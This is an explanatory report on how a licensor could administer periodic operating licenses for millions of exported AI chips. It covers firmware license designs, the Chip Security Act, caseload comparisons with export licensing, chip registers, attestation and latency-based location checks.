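# Administering the renewal of operating licenses for millions of AI chips

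## What an operating license for an AI chip is, and what renewal decides

An operating license for an AI chip is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. AI chips, also called accelerators, are the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Today such a chip works for anyone who has it and can power it. Under a licensing scheme, a chip that used up its allowance would stop or slow down until it received another license. The operator is the company or institution that runs the chips and applies for licenses. The licensor is the body that decides whether the operator gets the next license, and each such decision is a renewal.

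The idea grew out of export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some have reached China anyway after a legal sale to a third country. A smuggled chip that halts after a few weeks is worth much less than one that runs for years. As of December 2026, no government operates such a licensing scheme. One that did would need suitable chips and an office to find out where they are, read operators' reports, visit data centers, decide on licenses and hear complaints from the operators it turns down.

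### How the chip enforces the license

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) set out to describe the simplest licensing mechanism that could work on existing chips. It needs only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The mechanism is known in the technical literature as "offline licensing" because the chip can check a license without a live connection to the licensor.

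Petrie's license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, a license number, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key that nobody else holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which is enough to confirm a signature and useless for making one. The chip then works through a loop:

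1. When it starts up, or when an allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It tests the file. The device ID must match its own, the license number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be a sensible quantity (a negative number fails), and the signature must fit the regulator's public key.
3. If no file passes, the chip reports that it has no license and does no computation until it receives one.
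4. If a file passes, the chip records the license number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The device ID prevents an operator from using one license on thousands of chips, and the increasing license number prevents them from using the same license file twice.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, which is roughly typical for these chips, it would last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. A license for a 90-day quarter would need about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles. Petrie does not fix a term. A longer term would reduce operators' paperwork, but the regulator would take longer to halt chips in an emergency.

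Because licenses in this design count cycles instead of days, they never go out of date, and an operator could save them up and keep running after the licensor had stopped issuing them. Petrie's answer is attestation, a report signed with the chip's own key that proves its identity and the state of its firmware. The licensor would issue more licenses only after attestation showed that the chip had used the earlier ones. But in the basic design a chip loses its unspent allowance whenever it powers off, so an operator who restarts machines for maintenance would want to keep spare licenses, which the licensor wants to prevent.

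The chip's memory also limits how many times its license can be renewed. The chip has to record used license numbers where the operator cannot rewrite them, and Petrie suggests using the one-way fuses that some chips already use to block old firmware. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license burned one bit, 100 bits would cover weekly renewals for less than two years, or quarterly renewals for 25 years, not counting bits used by restarts.

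Petrie offers a variant for chips that have no such memory. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing some random data. The operator forwards the request, and the regulator signs it at once if it has already authorized that chip. The regulator makes the important decision when it authorizes the chip, and the signing is clerical. Any version of the scheme could separate these two steps. For example, a licensor could decide once about a whole data center and let a server generate the files for every chip in it.

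Licensing does not work on a chip that still accepts its old firmware. Petrie proposes that the operator raise a counter in the chip, which blocks earlier versions, and prove by attestation that the counter was raised. For chips already sold, a government could compel the update or make it a condition of favorable treatment on future purchases. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only design remains open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Theft of the regulator's private key would be worse, because the thief could write valid licenses for any chip. One precaution is to require signatures from several regulators.

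### What the other designs propose, and for which situations

Petrie was adding detail to a proposal outlined in two reports from January 2024. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes building a hardened security module into every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required an operating license, the chip would also need a current one. The license would be a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The report gives two cases for withholding it: the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or the user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process.

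CNAS proposes delivering the first operating licenses by firmware update, as an extra precaution on chips already bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later stages would add hardware that shows signs of tampering, and then hardware that resists it. CNAS estimated that the engineering work would take between 18 months and four years. How much hardening is enough depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who do not care whether they are discovered. A licensor can rely on what the chips report when facing the first kind of attacker, but much less when facing the last.

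Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, wrote the other January report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle describes technical solutions that would exempt chips from the export classifications that otherwise cover them. The report divides the mechanism into a license, a meter and a "throttling action", meaning whatever the chip does when the license runs out. Its list of things to meter includes elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Petrie picked clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The licensor can tell from a cycle count how long a chip ran, but not what it was doing.

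In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) summarize an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They see a use for licensing when chips go to countries with a heightened risk of theft or of re-export to a controlled destination. More broadly, they would allow it wherever the risks warrant it and national regulation or company policy authorizes it. They also cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip they already own. This is good evidence that the locking works as a product, but weaker evidence about administration, because a seller only has to confirm a payment, while a regulator would have to confirm facts about a building on another continent.

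The designs agree on first using licenses for exported chips that might be diverted, but differ on how far to extend them after that. CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues both look ahead to domestic rules or international agreements on large-scale AI training, under which licensing would also cover chips that never left the country where they were made or sold.

### Export licenses and operating licenses

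An export license is a government's permission to ship or transfer controlled goods. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses for AI chips. Once the chips have been transferred, they work whether or not the buyer keeps the promises in the application. If the buyer resells them to a prohibited customer, BIS can investigate, seek penalties and deny the next application, but it cannot make the chips stop working.

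O'Gara and colleagues say that the license a chip reads is "unrelated to other forms of licensing such as export approval licenses". That is right as a technical matter, but a government could link the two, as CNAS proposes. Under its proposal, early operating licenses would follow the terms of the export license, so a breach of those terms would be a reason not to renew. US export rules already make a loosely similar distinction between locked and working capabilities. Under BIS's guidance on encryption, a product whose encryption stays locked until someone supplies a license key or a signed certificate does not fall under the main encryption control before the encryption is activated.

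An official who approves a chip export makes a forecast about the buyer. Renewing the operating license means checking every quarter whether that forecast has held, by confirming whether the chips are still at the approved site, with the approved user, and doing approved work, and whether anyone has opened them.

An exported chip keeps running if officials do nothing, but a chip that needs an operating license shuts down unless they renew it. A licensor with a backlog would therefore halt law-abiding data centers without having decided anything about them. The licensor can make a wrong refusal, by denying renewal to an operator who meets the conditions, or a wrong renewal, by renewing the license of a chip that is missing, diverted or misused. Approving every application unless something looks odd would reduce wrong refusals but increase wrong renewals.

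### What the licensor would check

Four kinds of evidence could support a renewal.

| Evidence | What the licensor receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attested location | A signed reply from the chip, with a measurement that limits where the chip can be | Is the chip still where the operator says it is? |
| Usage reports | A record of how much, and sometimes for what, the chip ran during the license period | Did the chip's use stay within the terms? |
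| End-user declarations | A signed statement of who owns the chips, who uses them and for what purpose | Is the approved party still the one in control? |
| Inspection results | Findings from a visit to the data center | Do the machines in the racks match the records, and has anyone tampered with them? |

Location checks, inspections and declarations each have a weakness that another can partly cover. A location reply is reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who extracts the key and loads it onto a second device can send replies from somewhere the chip is not. An inspector could find the substitution, but sees only one site on one day. A declaration can name the customer behind a workload, which timing measurements cannot reveal, but it depends on the honesty of the person who signs it.

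Petrie's paper briefly covers declarations, usage and inspections. An application could "optionally" include information about the chip's owner, purpose and location. The operator would state the location itself, as Petrie's design does not include the signed and timed reply from the chip that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Attestation could show that the chip had used its earlier licenses. Unannounced inspections could check for tampering and missing chips, and the regulator could stop licensing any chips it found to be missing. Operators would collect their device IDs and submit them through a web portal or, at the simplest, by email. Petrie does not name the regulator, but says it should probably not be a chipmaker.

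The published designs describe the chip's side of the scheme in detail but the licensor's side only briefly. An engineer could start writing code from Petrie's four tests of a license file. Petrie's only instruction for deciding whether to sign that file is that the regulator verifies that the owner is authorized to use the chips. Petrie gives no standard of proof, no deadline, and no rule for a site where, say, three chips in ten thousand fail to answer. O'Gara and colleagues list "How should licenses be issued?" as an open question, mainly one of policy. They also leave open how large each allowance should be and how to run the scheme across hundreds of thousands of chips. These gaps are reasonable in papers about hardware, but they mean that estimates of how soon the technology could be ready (within a year, in Petrie's best case) are little help in predicting when a licensor could be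 ready.

### Where the law stands

No US statute creates operating licenses for AI chips, and the closest bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would not either. The bill, introduced in May 2025, aims to track where exported chips have gone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to the sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*.

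The text loosened as it went along. A draft amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) from August of that year required every covered chip to have a mechanism that permits location verification before export. By the following June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was offering a menu. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data center chips that go abroad, and any of these could qualify:

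- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- some other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

"Attestation" in this bill means a company's certification, not a report that a chip signs. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and parties. Press accounts tend to make the bill sound stricter than it is. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, says the bill requires chipmakers to track the location of their processors, but the June text makes this one of several options.

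The June text also does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and none of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. A license that halts the chip when the license expires plainly hinders functionality. The text does not forbid Commerce from requiring such a license, and a separate line preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Even so, a government that wanted operating licenses would be unwise to rely on this Act for the authority.

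It would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. On 15 July Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), circulated a news report that the Senate's package of amendments would include it. The Senate version contained it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the measure needed to enter the final package. Her anonymous sources said the measure had changed minimally. By then the negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The June amendment is therefore a good guide to what the Act will contain, but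 the enacted wording may differ.

Other measures from late 2026 also add information and legal duties without making a chip's operation depend on a periodic license. Nvidia will require some cloud providers abroad to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In November, a Commerce Department rule began restricting Chinese firms' remote use of large chip clusters.

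The Act would still help a future licensor. The June text lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from the companies that design, sell and distribute them. That record would supply much of what a licensor needs on location and end users, but it would contain no usage reports and would omit every chip that stayed in the United States.

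## How many renewals a fleet would generate, compared with export licensing today

A licensor's workload depends on how many chips need licenses, how long each license lasts, and whether officials make a decision for each chip or for a whole data center. Even the number of chips is uncertain, because chip companies do not consistently publish how many they sell.

### How many AI chips there are

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth and the resources behind it. In its market overview, updated in November 2026, Epoch estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped a total of roughly 20 million chips by the last quarter of 2025.

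Epoch AI infers most of its figures from financial data. Its *Methodology* sets out the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller. The researchers start with the revenue Nvidia reports from computing products, split it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divide each model's share by its estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. For the same chips, Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which undercounts Blackwell by about 15% but differs from Huang's combined total by only about 2%.

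In January 2026, Epoch AI published quarterly estimates for each chip model, which add up to 20.7 million chips. In March, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed its own figure. This lowers the total to about 19.6 million.

| Designer | Chips shipped by late 2025 (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million |
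| Google | 5.7 million |
| Amazon | 2.4 million |
| Huawei | 1.25 million |
| AMD | 0.8 million |

The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others. A US licensor could not realistically cover all of these chips, because Huawei's are Chinese and about 1.7 million of Nvidia's are models it made for the Chinese market while US rules allowed their sale.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips shipped, including those that are ready for installation but not yet running and those that owners have since retired. Retirements probably made little difference up to 2025, because Epoch thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years. Even if chips lasted three years, only those from 2022, fewer than 900,000 in Epoch's table, would have gone out of service by the end of 2025. The uncertainty in the estimates matters more, because for most chips the top of Epoch's 90%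 range is about twice the bottom.

Some of Epoch AI's headline figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, gives a world total of more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Google's TPU v5e counts as a fifth of one. Each chip would still need its own license file, so a licensor has to work from the physical count.

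The number of chips shipped has been growing more slowly than their computing power, at least at Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The January table has about 780,000 for the same quarter of 2025. Over that year, the computing power of quarterly shipments rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100 equivalents.

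About 8 million chips shipped in 2025, after the Amazon correction. If 2026 only matched that, the cumulative total would be about 28 million by the end of the year. Most would be in the United States. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. If chips are distributed in the same way as computing power, the remaining 18% would be about 5 million chips in other countries.

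### The example fleet

Suppose a licensor is responsible for 5 million chips at 2,000 sites run by 400 operators, and every license must be renewed every quarter. The published designs would probably start in countries other than the United States and China, and the chip count is close to the estimate for those countries. The numbers of sites and operators are round figures that aren't based on a survey.

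An average site in the example fleet has 2,500 chips, and an average operator has five sites and 12,500 chips. Real ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If five operators held the same share of the example fleet, they would have about 710,000 chips each, and the other 395 would average fewer than 4,000. Ownership of exported chips may be less concentrated, since the 71% includes these companies' huge data centers in the United States.

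### From chips to decisions

The number of renewals follows from one multiplication:

decisions a year = units licensed × renewals a year

The unit can be a chip, a site or an operator. The interval is an input, and a licensor would have to choose it on other grounds, such as how quickly it wants to be able to halt a diverted chip. For the example fleet, the formula gives these annual totals:

| Renewal interval | Decisions by chip | Decisions by site | Decisions by operator |
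|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5 million | 2,000 | 400 |
| Quarterly | 20 million | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Monthly | 60 million | 24,000 | 4,800 |
| Every 6.8 days | 270 million | 108,000 | 21,600 |

With quarterly renewal and 250 working days a year, an office would have to make 80,000 decisions a day if it decided chip by chip. It would make 32 a day if it decided by site, and six or seven if it decided by operator.

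When each decision covers more chips, a mistake also affects more of them. A wrong refusal stops one chip if licenses are renewed chip by chip, an average of 2,500 if they are renewed by site, and an average of 12,500 if they are renewed by operator. A wrong renewal can keep a whole site running when only part of it deserves a license. The licensor could reduce this problem by renewing a site while withholding files for particular chips, but it would have to investigate those chips separately, which would add to the 8,000 decisions.

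The 6.8-day interval comes from Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, uses up those cycles in about 588,000 seconds, so it would need about 54 licenses to run all year. At 2 GHz it would need about 63.

The difference in clock speed also complicates a quarterly schedule. An allowance that lasts 90 days on a 2 GHz chip would last about 106 days on a 1.7 GHz chip. To make all the licenses at a site expire together, a licensor would have to set a different allowance for each chip model. Otherwise the expiry dates would drift apart, and one site could need several renewals a quarter instead of one.

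A licensor can issue short licenses without making frequent decisions. Once an official has approved a site, a server can generate the license files, so the licensor could make 8,000 decisions a year and issue 270 million files. That averages between eight and nine files a second, a modest load for computers that sign messages. The licensor could also cut off a site within a week by stopping the server from issuing it new files.

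### The workload beside BIS's and the UK's

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export license applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days each. Its caseload therefore fell by about a fifth from fiscal 2023 to 2025, while the average review time rose by 63%.

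These applications cover every kind of good that BIS licenses, including firearms, chipmaking equipment and AI chips. Compared with the number of applications, renewing the example fleet chip by chip would produce about 656 times as many decisions, renewing it by site about a quarter as many, and renewing it by operator about a twentieth as many.

The ratio of 656 makes the task look much harder than it is, because it compares chips with transactions. One export license can cover thousands of chips. If an exporter applies to ship 10,000 of them to one data center, BIS counts one application, but chip-by-chip renewal would count 40,000 decisions in the first year. Because the chips share an owner, building and purpose, an official would judge those facts once for all 10,000. For each renewal, a computer would then check the chip's signed reply and sign a new file, which takes little computation.

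The site ratio is a better guide, but a quarter of BIS's caseload would not necessarily take a quarter of its effort, because BIS often needs other departments' opinions. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the timetable. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though the clock can stop in a few circumstances, such as while an applicant answers a question.

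A renewal would usually be simpler than an export application, because the licensor has dealt with the operator before and most of the facts will not have changed since the last quarter. But a site renewal requires fresh evidence about 2,500 running machines. Whether it takes officials more or fewer hours than an export application depends on how much of that evidence they read themselves.

A licensing office also has to answer inquiries. BIS's exporter services office answered 35,516 by phone and email in fiscal 2025, more than one for every application, though not all of them concerned pending applications. At the same ratio, a licensor with 8,000 site renewals would answer more than 9,000 inquiries a year. An operator whose data center is about to stop would probably call more often than an exporter whose shipment is late.

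The UK's export licensing caseload is closer in size to site renewal. Its government decided 10,921 applications for standard individual export licenses in 2025, and the 8,000 site renewals would be about 73% of that number. Each license lets an exporter send specified goods to a named recipient, up to a set quantity or value, so here too one decision can cover many items. The UK has long aimed to finish 70% of these cases within 20 working days and 99% within 60, though actual times vary from year to year. A case that took 60 working days would use 12 weeks of a 13-week quarter.

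### How many cases would be waiting

A result from queueing theory, known as Little's law, connects the speed of an office to the size of its backlog:

cases pending = arrivals per day × days each case takes

BIS's 30,500 applications in 2025 come to about 84 a day. At 62 days each, about 5,200 would be pending at any time, compared with about 3,950 based on the 2023 figures. So the number pending probably rose by almost a third, even though fewer applications were coming in.

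This is an approximation because the law assumes that as many cases leave as arrive over the period, and BIS reports the applications it processed, not the ones it received. If applications arrived faster than BIS finished them, the true backlog would be larger than 5,200.

For the example fleet, 8,000 site renewals a year means about 22 a day. If each review took 62 days, about 1,360 of the 2,000 sites would have a renewal under review at any time, because 62 days is about two thirds of a quarterly license. To keep fewer than 100 sites waiting, the licensor would have to decide each renewal in less than five days on average.

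Long reviews also make the evidence stale. An operator that had to apply 62 days before its license expired would apply about 29 days into the quarter. The licensor would then have about four weeks of reports from the current license period, unless it kept collecting evidence during the review. Because 62 days is an average, a careful operator would apply even earlier. BIS's 90-day limit would be of little use as a deadline for a license that lasts 91 days. If every file under Petrie's sample license needed its own 62-day review, the chip would use up nine licenses before the first decision arrived.

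The estimate of 22 renewals a day assumes that the licensor staggers expiry dates across each quarter. If every license expired on the last day of March, June, September or December, 2,000 cases would arrive at once. An office with enough staff to handle the yearly total, at 32 decisions per working day, would take the whole quarter to clear them, so the last sites would wait about three months.

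An interruption would affect a renewal office sooner than it would affect BIS. The federal government shut down for 43 days in the last quarter of 2025, which BIS says slowed license reviews at Commerce and its partner agencies. With staggered renewal dates, licenses for about 940 sites, holding 2.4 million chips in total, would expire over any 43 days. If the licensor could issue nothing during the shutdown and had no arrangement to extend licenses, all those chips would stop or slow down.

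### What exporters report about delay

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it processed licenses "expeditiously" in 2025, well within the 90-day benchmark despite the shutdown. Companies that apply for licenses describe much worse performance.

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses from senior export compliance staff, mostly at large companies. About two thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered about review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. A third reported averages of more than 240 days, all of them between 300 and 390. When asked about the past year, 78% said reviews had become longer.

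More than half of the firms reported losing sales or contracts because of licensing delays. Several had paid law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where an application stood, and CSIS points out that this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage.

The sample has biases, which CSIS acknowledges. Three trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, distributed the survey to their members, who have an interest in faster licensing. Firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and nobody could check what they reported. According to CSIS, the associations did not fund the research, write the questions or review the results before publication. But the semiconductor industry supplied most of the answers, so the survey is not independent of that industry's view of the problem.

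A second survey, which 31 companies answered in July 2026, had similar results. Zheng reports them in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, written for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China. Two thirds of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. Most said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

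These percentages count companies, not applications. A firm with one application stuck for 18 months and 50 approved within a month would count toward the 31%. The council's members also want to sell to China, where controls are tightest, so their applications are likely to take longer than the average for all exports. Some firms may have answered both surveys, in which case the two results are not fully independent.

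BIS's average and the companies' complaints can both be accurate. If 10% of applications took 300 days, the other 90% would need to average only about 36 days for the overall average to be 62. A chip company whose applications mostly fell in the slowest 10% would wait much longer than a typical exporter. BIS's average also includes only applications it has finished processing. An application that has been pending for two years doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it, so holding back difficult cases can temporarily lower the published figure.

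A licensor that published only an average would hide the same problem. Under a quarterly scheme, the share of sites that reached their expiry date without a decision would be more useful. If 1% of the 8,000 site renewals each year ran late, there would be 80 cases a year in which a site's chips, 2,500 on average, had no current license, even if the other 99% of renewals were processed quickly.

It is less clear how much of the delay comes from a shortage of capacity. CSIS concludes that the problems "appear primarily administrative" and recommends more licensing officers, better case-tracking systems and more authority for career staff over routine cases. Yet several of its respondents said that applications for China seemed to be waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from BIS's leadership. The 20 firms that listed China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, against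 135 for the other seven, though these samples are small. BIS presents stricter review as an achievement. It says in its annual report that it ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" and granted only 16 new licenses between April and December 2025 for companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted parties.

More staff would shorten a queue of cases waiting to be read, but would do little for cases that officials have read and their superiors have chosen not to decide. In a renewal scheme, holding a case this way would amount to refusing it once the current license ran out.

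## Confirming which chips are where

To detect missing chips, a licensor needs a register with one entry for each licensed chip, recording where that chip should be. At every renewal, the licensor would compare the register with signed replies from the chips.

### What the register contains

| Entry | Meaning | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | A number that no other chip has | Manufacturer |
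| Public key | The key that confirms the chip's signatures | Manufacturer |
| Owner | The company that holds title to the chip | Seller and owner |
| Operator | The company that runs the chip and applies for renewal | Operator |
| Approved site | The data center where the chip may run | Operator, subject to the licensor's approval |
| Status | Running, spare, in transit, under repair or retired | Operator |

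The owner and the operator need separate entries because a cloud company may run chips that it leases from somebody else.

The register would be easy to store but harder to fill in correctly. At two kilobytes an entry, 5 million entries would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A manufacturer knows which chips it made, but other companies build many of them into servers and sell those on. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, describes a recent case in which Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data center, in servers that had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. It adds that Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, so even the government of the country where the chips arrive may lack a list of who has them.

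Export controls do not fill this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these controls assume officials can check on buyers after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither ability.

For chips already in use, operators could submit their device IDs, as Petrie suggests, and the licensor could match them against the manufacturer's list of keys. If two operators claimed the same ID, at least one of them would be mistaken or lying. Unlike a register used only for tracking, this one would give owners a strong reason to register their chips, because unregistered chips would not get a license.

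### How entries go out of date

Even a perfect register would start to go wrong within days, as chips fail and companies buy, sell and move equipment.

| Event | What the operator would report | What the licensor would do |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fails | Its ID, the date and where it is going | Stop issuing licenses for that ID |
| A new chip replaces it | The new ID | Confirm the ID with the manufacturer, challenge the chip and add it to the site |
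| An owner resells chips | Seller and buyer each list the IDs and the date of sale | Withhold licenses until it has approved the buyer |
| Chips move to another site | The IDs, both addresses and the dates, before the move | Approve the new site and check the location on arrival |
| Two companies merge | The new legal owner and who controls it | Review the new owner once, then update every entry |

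The licensor should require replies from the new chip before issuing a license, but an operator with a broken machine will want to install a spare within hours. One solution is to register spares in advance and license each one only when the operator installs it. An unlicensed spare can't do any work, so keeping a few hundred in a storeroom poses little risk.

An operator might also report a working chip as broken and then sell it. This would be an easy way to remove a chip from a tracking scheme's records, but under a licensing scheme the report would also stop the chip's licenses, so it wouldn't run for the buyer. The trick would work only if the buyer could register the chip again under another name. A licensor should therefore treat the return of a retired ID as a reason to investigate, while allowing for manufacturers that repair chips and send them to new customers.

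The number of corrections to the register depends on how often chips fail. Each failure requires two changes, because the operator removes one chip and adds another, so every 1% of the example fleet that fails in a year means 50,000 failed chips and 100,000 changes. At an assumed failure rate of 5%, the fleet would have 250,000 failures and 500,000 changes a year, or 2,000 every working day. An average site would replace about 31 of its 2,500 chips each quarter, so the list of chips would change between almost all renewals. A licensor would need manufacturers' repair records to replace the assumed rate with a measured one.

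Routine replacement of old chips could add more changes. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years. At that rate, an established fleet of constant size would replace 830,000 to 1.7 million chips a year, requiring 1.7 million to 3.3 million changes to the register. Those totals probably include failures, so adding them to the 500,000 would count some failures twice. A young, growing fleet would retire fewer chips. Retirements also tend to come in large batches, which are easier to process than single failures because one form can cover a whole room of servers.

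Mergers are rarer but change more entries at once. The sale of an average operator in the example fleet would change the owner of 12,500 chips. If one of the five largest operators reorganized its subsidiaries, 710,000 entries might need a new legal name, even though no chips had moved. The licensor would have to review who controls the new owner, but it could update the register with a single command.

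Software would have to process nearly all these changes. Officials would handle the ones that don't match other records, such as a replacement chip that the manufacturer has no record of shipping to that customer. Even honest operators will file some reports late. If they were late in reporting 1% of the 500,000 changes that failures cause each year, 5,000 entries a year would be temporarily wrong.

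### How a chip proves its identity

The licensor can find out whether a registered chip still exists, and whether anyone has changed its firmware, by asking it for an attestation. Nvidia already offers this for some of its chips, and Intel sells a service that uses Nvidia's. With a licensor asking the questions, the process would work like this:

1. The licensor generates a long random number and sends it to the server that contains the chip.
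2. The server passes the number to the chip. The chip measures its firmware and settings, which produces a set of short digital fingerprints, and signs them together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server sends back the signed report, along with certificates that connect the chip's key to the manufacturer's own key.
4. The licensor checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, that the manufacturer has not revoked them, that the signature is valid and that the random number is the one it sent.
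5. It compares the fingerprints with reference values that the manufacturer publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.
6. It looks up the chip's ID in the register to see whether the chip belongs to this operator and site.

The random number prevents the operator from recording a good report and sending it again after selling the chip. This works only if the licensor chooses the number. Intel (2026) describes a service with a mode in which the customer's software generates the number. That is fine for a customer checking its own machines, but an operator who could choose the numbers could collect a year's worth of signed reports in an afternoon and then ship the chips abroad.

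Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For each chip, it lists a 48-digit ID, the model, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the fingerprints matched. It also records whether the service fetched the reference values. A licensor would need that detail to distinguish tampering with the chip from a file missing from the manufacturer's server, since either can make a check fail.

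The checks require little computing. Intel accepts up to eight chips in one request, so challenging every chip once would take 313 requests at an average site and 625,000 across the example fleet. Even if the licensor did this every day, it would handle only about seven requests a second.

Depending on the manufacturer is a bigger problem. Intel sends the chip's report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service to be checked, and if that service is slow or offline, Intel returns no result. The random number may expire during a long delay, so Intel advises its customers to write software that tries again. Intel can also check the report on its own equipment, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A licensor that copied this arrangement would need Nvidia's cooperation for as long as the chips ran. It would also need a rule for days when Nvidia's servers were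 down, so that it did not count several thousand working chips as missing.

Attestation gives strong evidence about chips that respond but almost none about the rest. A chip that doesn't respond might be in Shanghai, but it might also be broken, switched off for maintenance or behind a faulty network switch.

Attestation does not cover every chip. In a technical post on Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers, Nvidia (2026) limits attestation to its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Intel's service also accepts the H100, from the older Hopper generation, so Hopper chips can produce signed reports even though Fleet Intelligence does not collect them. Going by Jensen Huang's figures for October 2025, a licensor that relied on Fleet Intelligence could not have attested 57% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China. The licensor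 would also need equivalent arrangements with Google, Amazon and AMD, which together account for almost as many chips as Nvidia in Epoch AI's estimates.

### How the time a reply takes limits a chip's location

A valid attestation doesn't reveal where the chip is. The operator's server in Malaysia could receive the random number, forward it to a chip in China and send back a perfectly good signature. To catch this, the licensor can measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be close by. The rule is:

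maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
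| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

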